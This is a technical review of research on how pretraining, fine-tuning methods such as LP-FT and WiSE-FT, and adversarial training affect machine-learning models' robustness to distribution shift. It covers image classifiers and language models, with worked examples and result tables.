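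Suppose a model learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which most dogs are outdoors, and is then tested on photographs with more indoor dogs. This shift is in-support, because any of the new photographs could also have appeared in the training set (the labelled data for the task). If the training photographs all show daytime scenes and the new ones show night scenes, the shift is out-of-support. A pretrained model may have seen millions of night photographs before being fine-tuned on daytime cats and dogs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining can therefore help with the night scenes but not with the indoor dogs.

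### Why the task's data override pretraining

Their argument starts from logistic regression, and a toy classifier with two weights is enough to show how it works. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a cat and $-1$ for a dog. The first input, $x_1$, is $+1$ indoors and $-1$ outdoors. The second, $x_2$, measures darkness and is zero in every daytime photograph. The classifier predicts the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and fine-tuning minimises

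$$L(w) = \sum \log\left(1 + e^{-y(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)}\right)$$

The gradients with respect to the two weights are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = -\sum \frac{y\,x_1}{1+e^{y w_1 x_1}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = 0$$

The second gradient is zero because $x_2$ is zero in every training example, so gradient descent leaves $w_2$ at its pretrained value. It moves $w_1$ to the one value that minimises the loss, wherever $w_1$ started. That value is $\log 9$, or about 2.20, because the setting matches the animal in 90% of the photographs.

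Suppose the pretrained model had given zero weight to both the setting and the darkness. Fine-tuning would still raise $w_1$ to 2.20, and the model would label every indoor animal a cat. If the new photographs reversed the pattern, it would get 10% of them right, the same as a model trained from random weights.

The starting point does matter for night photographs. Suppose $x_2$ is 1 in these photographs and a random start set $w_2$ to 3. An outdoor dog then gets a score of $-2.20 + 3 = 0.80$, so the model classifies it and every other animal photographed at night as a cat. The pretrained model has $w_2 = 0$, so it gives the same answers at night as by day.

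Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove this for any number of features. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace $W$, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^* + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\mathrm{init}}$$

where $w^*$ depends only on the training data and the second term is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to $W$. So if the classifier could also see the animal, the data would still determine how much weight it gives to the animal and how much to the setting.

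The proof covers only linear classifiers whose loss has a minimum, which excludes data they can separate perfectly. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, and two that do can still disagree about new inputs from the training distribution. The theorem therefore suggests what to look for in deep networks, but it doesn't establish how they behave.

### Tests on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore altered ImageNet to create two shifts of each type.

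| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes supply 20% of the images | The same classes supply 80% | In-support | Close to zero |
| New tint | No tint | Random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
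| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The baseline was a vision transformer trained from scratch and tested at different stages of training. The comparison models were fine-tuned versions of CLIP and another pretrained transformer. Two gentler ways of starting the fine-tuning made no difference on the in-support shifts.

The one exception was that the pretrained models gained some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that images with a random tint were so rare that the shift was almost out-of-support, and that a pretrained model learns more from a few counterexamples. They cite a 2020 study by Lifu Tu and colleagues that found the same in language models. The cats-and-dogs example uses the same percentage, so pretraining may help a little there after all.

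Real shifts usually mix the two types. To separate them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet images from those in a shifted test set. They called a shifted image in-support if, by the classifier's estimate, it was at least one fifth as likely to come from ImageNet as from the shifted set. They then compared 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet with 78 models trained from scratch.

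On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on out-of-support images than on in-support ones. Out-of-support images are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement, but a large difference remained after reweighting the images to match the two groups in difficulty. But only 162 of about 51,000 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions were in-support.

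On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's own procedure, no pretrained model gained more than 1.80 points. The largest model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest, as Recht and colleagues had, that these photographs are harder rather than unfamiliar. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues' procedure labelled 8,080 of the 10,000 images out-of-support, and pretraining hardly helped on those either. Their rule is only that pretraining *can* help with unfamiliar inputs, so this result doesn't contradict it, but does make it harder to test. The 1.80-point maximum is for these fine-tuned models. Zero-shot CLIP had done better on ImageNet-V2, and fine-tuning can itself reduce robustness.

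### Adding a method against bias

If pretraining and de-biasing methods fix different errors, using both should fix more than either does alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the WILDS satellite images, where a model has to handle both images from later years and images from regions that are rare in the training data.

To address the bias between regions, the study used deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on data weighted so that every group counts equally. Pretraining and reweighting each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, and the combined model got most of both sets right, which is good evidence that they address separate failures. But the reweighting used the benchmark's out-of-distribution validation set, so some of its gain may come from seeing shifted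 data rather than from balancing the regions.

A second experiment changed the data instead of the training method. The task in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, is to tell blond hair from other hair. Of the people pictured, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model that calls every man "not blond" is right about 98% of them. Models trained from scratch on CelebA did very badly on their worst group, and a CLIP model fine-tuned on all of it had little effective robustness over them.

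Cohen-Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same CLIP model on just 64 images. Half were portraits of women from CelebA, and the other half were copies in which an image-editing program had changed only the hair colour. The resulting model was accurate and much more robust than the one fine-tuned on the full collection. It also worked on men, although it had seen none during fine-tuning. Models trained from scratch on such images were robust too, but far less accurate, even with many more examples.

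Pretraining supplied the variety here, which is why the fine-tuning data could be so narrow. The edited pairs also avoid the need to label the groups that the bias affects, which Group DRO and similar methods require. Because the images in a pair differ only in hair colour, every other feature is useless for prediction, including ones nobody has thought of. However, this approach requires changing the relevant feature alone. This is easy for hair, but a pathologist would have trouble producing two slides that differ only in whether they contain a tumour. The figure of 64 images also slightly understates the data required, because the researchers chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 sets of that size.

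### Do larger models take fewer shortcuts?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that more pretraining data and larger models cannot overcome bias in the task's data, though their experiments provide more evidence about pretraining than about size. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested size separately by training networks from scratch on biased datasets. Going from a ResNet-50 to a ResNet-152 did not raise accuracy on Waterbirds and had no effect on the tumour slides of Camelyon17. On the satellite images, going from a ResNet-50 to a ResNet-101 helped, but going further to a ResNet-152 did not.

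Li and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the way classifiers learn. Once a network can confidently label most waterbirds by the water behind them, its error on those pictures is close to zero, so training on them does little to teach it what the birds look like. It can then memorise the few birds on the wrong background. A bigger network can memorise more, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which added size made out-of-distribution accuracy worse.

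Their alternative is a generative classifier. An ordinary classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image. A generative one learns $p(x \mid y)$, how probable the whole image is for each label, and picks the label that maximises $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. It has to model the bird as well as the background, because both are part of the image. They used diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, for images and a small language model for text. The table gives percentage accuracy under shift.

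| Dataset | Score | Ordinary training | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | Worst region, later years | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| Online comments | Worst group | 53.3 | 61.4 |

These are large gains for a method that needs no group labels, and Li and colleagues chose every model by its ID accuracy, without tuning on the shifted data. But some of the gains are less impressive than they look. The diffusion models worked on images compressed by a pretrained encoder, and replacing it with a simple encoder fitted to the Waterbirds data lowered the Waterbirds score from 79.4% to 61.7%. On CelebA, just balancing the classes brought an ordinary classifier to 68.9%. On the online comments, overall accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Classifying an image this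 way also takes far too much computation to be practical at present.

Larger generative classifiers did better on the satellite images and the comments, but on Camelyon17 a small model clearly beat one 5.5 times as large on data from the new hospital. None of this tests pretraining at CLIP's scale. In a preliminary comparison on CelebA, fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 helped, but its effective robustness stayed below the generative classifier's.

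*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tests much larger pretrained vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on slightly altered copies of images. The alterations include moving, cropping, scaling and rotating the picture, and printing text on it such as "Answer is B". The table gives results on SEEDBench, a multiple-choice test.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Answers changed by printed text | Images with at least one changed answer |
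|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

In each family, the larger models were more accurate but generally no more stable, though the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was more stable than the 4-billion one. As models grew, the alterations generally turned more right answers into wrong ones and more wrong answers into right ones. These changes can nearly cancel. For the smallest Qwen model, moving the picture turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, out of 27,944, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

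These results are weaker evidence about distribution shift than they appear, though an unstable answer is still a problem for someone who relies on it. A model that ignored the picture would never change its answer, so the weakest model here may look stable because it makes little use of the picture. The printed text acts as an instruction, and a larger model may follow it more often because it is better at reading. Cropping and rotation are synthetic shifts, and how earlier image models performed under such shifts was a poor guide to their behaviour on new photographs.

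### Language models

The same question arises for language models, which pretrain on even broader data. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined the field's work on OOD robustness and introduced BOSS, a benchmark covering five tasks, including sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and question answering. Each task has one large in-distribution dataset and three OOD ones, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). For example, a model might learn sentiment from Amazon reviews and then be tested on text built to mislead models trained on standard sentiment data.

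*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) fine-tuned 19 models on nine training sets and tested them on up to 14 OOD sets per training set. It counted 14 successes, but many other test sets remained failures. It also questioned why anyone should expect robustness from models trained on datasets commonly used to study shortcuts. Training an 11-billion-parameter model on a better dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another made it more robust on several of the difficult test sets. As with the 64 portraits, better task data helped a model that was already large and pretrained.

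People now often use language models without fine-tuning them on the task, so there may be no task dataset to introduce bias. But pretraining can introduce its own biases. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a model pretrained on ImageNet remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a dataset with no tennis ball class. For language, an obvious bias is that web text contains far more standard English than other varieties.

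*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on the same multiple-choice questions in several varieties of English. On questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points on a reading test and by 7 to 20 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The drops were especially large for Singaporean and African American English. Singaporean English was also the least predictable variety to a separate language model, which fits the idea that rare text causes the errors. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of dialect, because some of the correct answers in standard English were lucky guesses, and any rewording would have lowered the score. The drops were smaller when all questions were counted.

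Some kinds of progress do seem to narrow the gap between standard English and other varieties. *Trans-EnV* (2025) tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, and found that those with strong reasoning abilities were more robust. It reported maximum drops of 12.5% on dialects and 46.3% on the English of second-language learners. The average drop on dialects was 4.7% for reasoning questions and 1.3% for knowledge questions. Dialect doesn't always lower accuracy. *EnDive* (2025) found lower accuracy on dialects in general, but GPT-4o-mini solved 92.1% of a set of school maths problems in Indian English and 88.9% in standard English.

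All three studies converted standard questions into other varieties, so the shifts are synthetic and some errors may come from the conversion. Models also did consistently worse on natural dialogues in Indian English than on those in American English, in work by Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi described in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026). The models in most of these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have smaller gaps.

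*DialectLLM* (2026) tested whether models can recognise a dialect at all. Even Claude Opus 4.1 had trouble identifying and producing varieties such as Nigerian or Philippine English. Smaller models became worse at identifying the dialect as a conversation went on, although each turn gave them more evidence. This suggests that longer conversations are a second distribution shift, and training on more text in the same dialect would not necessarily fix it.

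Converting unfamiliar inputs into familiar ones can sometimes help where pretraining has not. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* cites a 2026 project that collected more than 13,000 pairs of dialect and standard sentences from all 63 Vietnamese provinces. Converting dialect into standard Vietnamese before the main task improved both machine translation and sentiment analysis. The main model doesn't have to change, but someone has to know which dialects to expect and collect sentences in them.

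Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had listed extrapolation across time among the failures that pretraining was unlikely to fix. Pretraining did help on the later satellite images, but those date from 2016 and 2017, and CLIP's web data may well have included pictures from the same years. A language model has no such advantage with events or expressions that appear after its training. More old text would not contain them, so developers have to keep retraining the model or give it recent documents.

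## What happens to robustness when a pretrained model is fine-tuned?

Two of the results so far seem to contradict each other. Zero-shot CLIP loses only about half as much accuracy on ImageNet-V2 as ordinary models do, but none of the fine-tuned pretrained models that Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared was more than 1.8 points above the baseline on that test set.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured one large CLIP model both ways. Zero-shot, it scored 76.6% on ImageNet and 70.5% on ImageNet-V2. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it scored 86.2% and 76.8%. The baseline for comparison can come from Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, who fitted this line to ordinary models:

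$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(0.9225\,\mathrm{logit}(x) - 0.4896\big)$$

Given CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, the baseline predicts 64.7% on ImageNet-V2 for the zero-shot model and 76.9% for the fine-tuned one. Zero-shot CLIP is 5.8 points above its prediction, while fine-tuned CLIP almost exactly matches its own. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 6.3 points, but an ordinary model that improved as much on ImageNet would have gained 12.2. Both results are therefore correct, and fine-tuning explains why they differ.

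On the other shifts, fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy, from 89.0% to 79.8% on ImageNet-R and from 77.7% to 65.4% on ImageNet-A.

### When the robustness disappears

Andreassen and colleagues tracked this loss by testing models after every epoch of fine-tuning. Most of their models were Google image networks pretrained on labelled photographs, in some cases on the company's private JFT collection. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. It was gone by the end on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

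Stopping fine-tuning when effective robustness peaks preserves more of that robustness but leaves the model less accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, because accuracy on both was still rising at that point.

Andreassen and colleagues also used one of the Google networks zero-shot, by matching its original classes to ImageNet's. It was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than CLIP but had the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. It had learned from labels instead of captions, which is more evidence that CLIP's robustness didn't depend on language.

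At peak robustness, the best model correctly classified about 10% of the ImageNet test images that every ordinary model got wrong. By the end of fine-tuning, its predictions were much more like the ordinary models' predictions.

An experiment by Andreassen and colleagues suggests that forgetting the pretraining task isn't what makes a network lose effective robustness during fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Keeping the original classes and changing the order of easy and hard examples didn't help either.

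### The random output layer

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a mechanism for part of the loss of robustness. Fine-tuning usually begins by adding a new output layer with random weights. While this layer learns, gradient descent also changes the features below it, most of all for inputs like the fine-tuning data. The output layer then fits the altered features and works less well on inputs whose features have changed less.

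A model with a single feature is enough to show the effect:

$$f(x) = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

Suppose a model predicts $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$ and the right answer is always $x_1 + x_2$. Pretraining has already found the perfect feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so fine-tuning only needs to set the output weight $v$ to 1. Every fine-tuning example has $x_2 = 0$, so $b_2$ never changes. If $v$ starts at 0 and the learning steps are tiny, gradient descent keeps $b_1^2 - v^2$ constant. Training ends when $vb_1 = 1$, which gives $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The model is now correct on all inputs with $x_2 = 0$, but for $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ it outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

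Linear probing avoids this by training only the output layer. In the example it finds $v = 1$ and is right everywhere. With real features, which are never perfect, it can't correct their flaws, so Kumar and colleagues recommend linear probing first and then fine-tuning the whole network (LP-FT). The output layer is then already good when the features start to change. They averaged ID accuracy over six datasets and OOD accuracy over ten shifts:

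| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early did not work as well. Even when Kumar and colleagues used out-of-distribution (OOD) test data to choose when to stop, its OOD accuracy averaged only 61.3%.

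The evidence that LP-FT (linear probing followed by fine-tuning) helps preserve robustness is stronger than the evidence for the proposed explanation, which is that ordinary fine-tuning changes the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. LP-FT moved both about a twentieth as much. The proof that LP-FT avoids distorting the features also applies only when the pretrained features are perfect, in which case linear probing alone would be enough.

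The mechanism also can't explain the loss on ImageNet-V2, since linear probing did worse than fine-tuning there (69.7% against 71.5%). A random output layer can't be the only cause on the other shifts, because Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from CLIP's zero-shot classifier and still lost accuracy. Their group and Kumar's both tested a smaller CLIP model, whose zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-R was 77.6%. Accuracy fell to 65.6% when Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned from the zero-shot classifier, and to 52.4% when Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned from a random output layer. The two studies differ in other settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that starting from the zero-shot classifier prevents about half of the loss.

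### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues' own method, WiSE-FT, lets fine-tuning do its damage and then partly reverses it. It averages each weight of the fine-tuned model with the same weight in the zero-shot model:

$$\theta = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + a\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Setting $a = 0$ gives the zero-shot model, and $a = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smaller CLIP model. The average covers ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The last column is effective robustness in points, calculated from Andreassen and colleagues' line.

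| $a$ | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Average of five shifts | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 61.9 | 58.1 | 6.5 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 69.9 | 63.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 63.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 70.9 | 53.8 | 0.5 |

At $a = 0.5$, WiSE-FT's averaged model is more accurate than both of the models it averages, on ImageNet and under distribution shift, where it beats the fine-tuned model by 9.2 points. But effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 still falls steadily as $a$ rises, so WiSE-FT improves accuracy there without keeping most of CLIP's original advantage over the baseline.

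Averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models works surprisingly well, given that averaging two networks trained from different random weights typically gives one that is no better than guessing. A fine-tuned model, however, starts from the pretrained weights, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Earlier researchers had found the same between two models fine-tuned from a shared starting point. Why the models along the line are so good is still an open question.

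Weight averaging is easier to understand when fine-tuning changes only the output layer. The scores are linear in that layer's weights, so averaging the weights also averages the two models' scores. Suppose that, for a sketch of a dog, the zero-shot model scores "dog" 4 points above "cat", while the fine-tuned model scores "cat" 1 point above "dog". The averaged model scores "dog" 1.5 points above "cat". Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model did tend to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so the more accurate model usually determined the averaged model's prediction.

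WiSE-FT also makes the choice of training settings less risky. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Someone with only ImageNet data couldn't have told which model would do better under shift. Averaging recovered most of the accuracy lost to the worse learning rate. The best mixing weight $a$ depends on the shift, but 0.5 was close to the best in most of the paper's experiments.

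The gains extended beyond variants of ImageNet. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, setting $a = 0.5$ raised accuracy under shift by 3.5 points on the WILDS satellite images and by 6.2 points on the wildlife camera images. Zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on both, so skipping fine-tuning would not have been a serious alternative.

### Small datasets and very large models

Many people fine-tune because they have far less data than ImageNet contains. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark for this situation. It fine-tunes a model on one of eight shifted versions of ImageNet, tests it on the other seven, and repeats this for each version. The table gives the average change in accuracy on the test sets, in percentage points, for vision transformers of the same size.

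| Method | ImageNet (1.3 million images) | ImageNet-21K (14 million) | OpenAI's CLIP data (400 million) | LAION-2B (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| LP-FT | 2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 3.6 | 1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 2.8 | 0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 |
| Linear probing | 0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The models with the most pretraining data lost so much accuracy during fine-tuning that they ended up below the model trained on ImageNet alone. LP-FT hardly helped, which makes sense because these models already had a trained ImageNet output layer. Linear probing preserved accuracy best on the two largest datasets, though it usually learns the new task less well. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier training.

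The 38-point loss is far larger than the 5-point loss Wortsman and colleagues saw with a large CLIP model, and the small fine-tuning sets seem to be a major cause. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on small subsets of ImageNet's training data, accuracy fell on ImageNet itself as well as on the shifted test sets, so the damage was not limited to robustness. It persisted at other learning rates, and the models that collapsed had learned the new data more slowly than the others, which counts against simple overfitting. Hwang and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear.

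The amount of pretraining data seems to matter. Among smaller CLIP models, the average loss was 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million LAION pairs, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after 2 billion.

By contrast, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues found in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) that more pretraining data made fine-tuned models more robust. They varied the pretraining data and then fine-tuned on 129,000 wildlife-camera pictures. Pretraining on just 25,000 images gave a clear gain in effective robustness over training from scratch, while 5,000 gave almost none. The content of the images mattered little, as models pretrained only on ImageNet's objects were as robust at recognising animals in new places as models pretrained only on its animals.

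The two studies are compatible, because most of Ramanujan and colleagues' experiments used at most 1.3 million pretraining images and a much larger fine-tuning set. Unlike Andreassen and colleagues, Ramanujan and colleagues also saw no decline in effective robustness during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always erase the robustness gained from pretraining, and ImageNet-V2 may be an unusually bad case.

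*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results for people with few labels. CLIP was generally more robust on ImageNet, but with small training sets of wildlife pictures or tumour slides, a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels beat CLIP on both familiar and shifted data. Several fine-tuning methods that helped on the full set of tumour slides failed with about 3,000 or 15,000 of them. WiSE-FT applied to CLIP was the exception, and it was also the only method that significantly improved CLIP's robustness on the wildlife pictures.

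### Did robustness research move to fine-tuning?

These methods produce much larger gains than earlier robustness methods did on average in DomainBed. For the large CLIP model, WiSE-FT raised average accuracy under shift from 68.6% with standard fine-tuning to 76.9%. However, the zero-shot model had already scored 73.4%, so more than half of that gain only recovered what fine-tuning had lost. The methods also depend on pretraining to supply the robustness. With that qualification, the claim that targeted research moved to the fine-tuning step fairly describes this work.

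The methods require so little compute that almost anyone can use them. WiSE-FT takes a few lines of code, needs no extra training and produces a single model that takes no more compute to run. It can also be combined with other methods, since it works however the fine-tuned weights were produced. For example, *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) proposes a different way to fine-tune CLIP and then averages the result with the zero-shot model. It also tests training a model to imitate a WiSE-FT average, which worked significantly better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than the paper's own method, especially on shifted data.

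Weight averaging has since spread to language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from fine-tuning on worked solutions. The late checkpoint is more often right on its first attempt, the early one produces more varied attempts, and the average keeps both advantages. Starting reinforcement learning from the averaged model also led to higher first-attempt accuracy with less data than starting from either checkpoint. These results are evidence that the technique is useful beyond image classifiers, but they don't test robustness to distribution shift or address the separate problem that narrow fine-tuning can broadly change a language model's behavior.

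The case for using these methods in practice still rests on benchmarks. Researchers at OpenAI and the Toyota Research Institute co-wrote the WiSE-FT paper with Wortsman, so companies that build such systems knew of the method from the start, but this doesn't show that any product uses it.

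## Has scale made models robust to adversarial inputs?

The shifts covered so far, such as differences in stains between hospitals, arose independently of the model being tested. An adversary instead chooses inputs after the developer has fixed the model's weights, and can search for any that the model gets wrong, however rare.

A linear classifier shows how much more a chosen change can matter than a random one. Suppose the classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, and each value may change by at most $\epsilon$. If every value moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. If someone who knows the weights picks the direction of every change, the changes all add up, and the score shifts by $\epsilon\sum|w_i|$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values.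 With weights of equal size, the chosen changes move the score $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times as far as the random ones, so a model that is almost unaffected by random noise can still fail on chosen changes of the same size.

Average accuracy barely reflects a model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that even where machines outperform people, an adversary can often reduce their accuracy to the level of random guessing. It calls adversarial robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance".

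### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training replaces the average error in the training objective with the worst error an adversary could cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for its error, and $S$ for the set of permitted changes. In the most common test, no pixel value may change by more than 8/255 of its full range, a change people usually don't notice. The inner maximisation searches for the most harmful change to each image, and the outer minimisation trains the model on the changed images.

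In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step search takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Robust learning also needs more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) trained networks on random subsets of image datasets and kept the best settings for each subset size. The networks needed significantly more examples to reach any given accuracy on adversarial test images than on ordinary ones.

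Unlabelled data, which are plentiful on the web, can improve robustness, but they have to be used in adversarial training. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the worst-case error into a part that measures accuracy and a part that measures whether predictions stay the same when the input changes. The second part needs no labels, and extra unlabelled images improved adversarially trained networks. Even with adversarial training, more data may not close the gap in test error between adversarially trained and ordinary models. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more data can widen this gap in simple statistical models.

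### Image classifiers

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every model with the same four standard attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with ordinary networks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes instead of ten. The first two percentage columns show averages for the models in each row, and the last column shows their average difference, in percentage points, from ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

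| Test | Models | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Difference from ordinary networks on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel value changed by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, a weaker limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 |

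The last column is approximate for the CIFAR tests because Bunzel often had to use the figure for a related design when nobody had published one for the exact design. With exact matches only, the difference on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points.

Progress on the first test has been slow. The best accuracy under attack was 71.07% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in 2024, and another model from that year reached 75.28%. That was still the record in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, whose newest entries dated from 2024. The leaderboard can't show whether progress stopped or researchers lost interest in this test. The record model also gets only 93.6% of unaltered images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them.

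Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the models were simply too small. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images in CIFAR-10's style, and fitted a formula to the resulting error:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. (The full version also accounts for the quality of the generated images.) The fit predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much compute goes into training.

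To find out why accuracy should have a ceiling, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test images that their best model had misclassified. On average, they classified about 64% correctly. If they had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid, because the object was no longer recognisable or looked like something else. Without these images, the model's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

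So a fault in the test explains part of the apparent failure. The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on three raters from the research team and on the assumption that people would make no mistakes on the images the model got right. But even on the valid images, the model was 17 points behind people.

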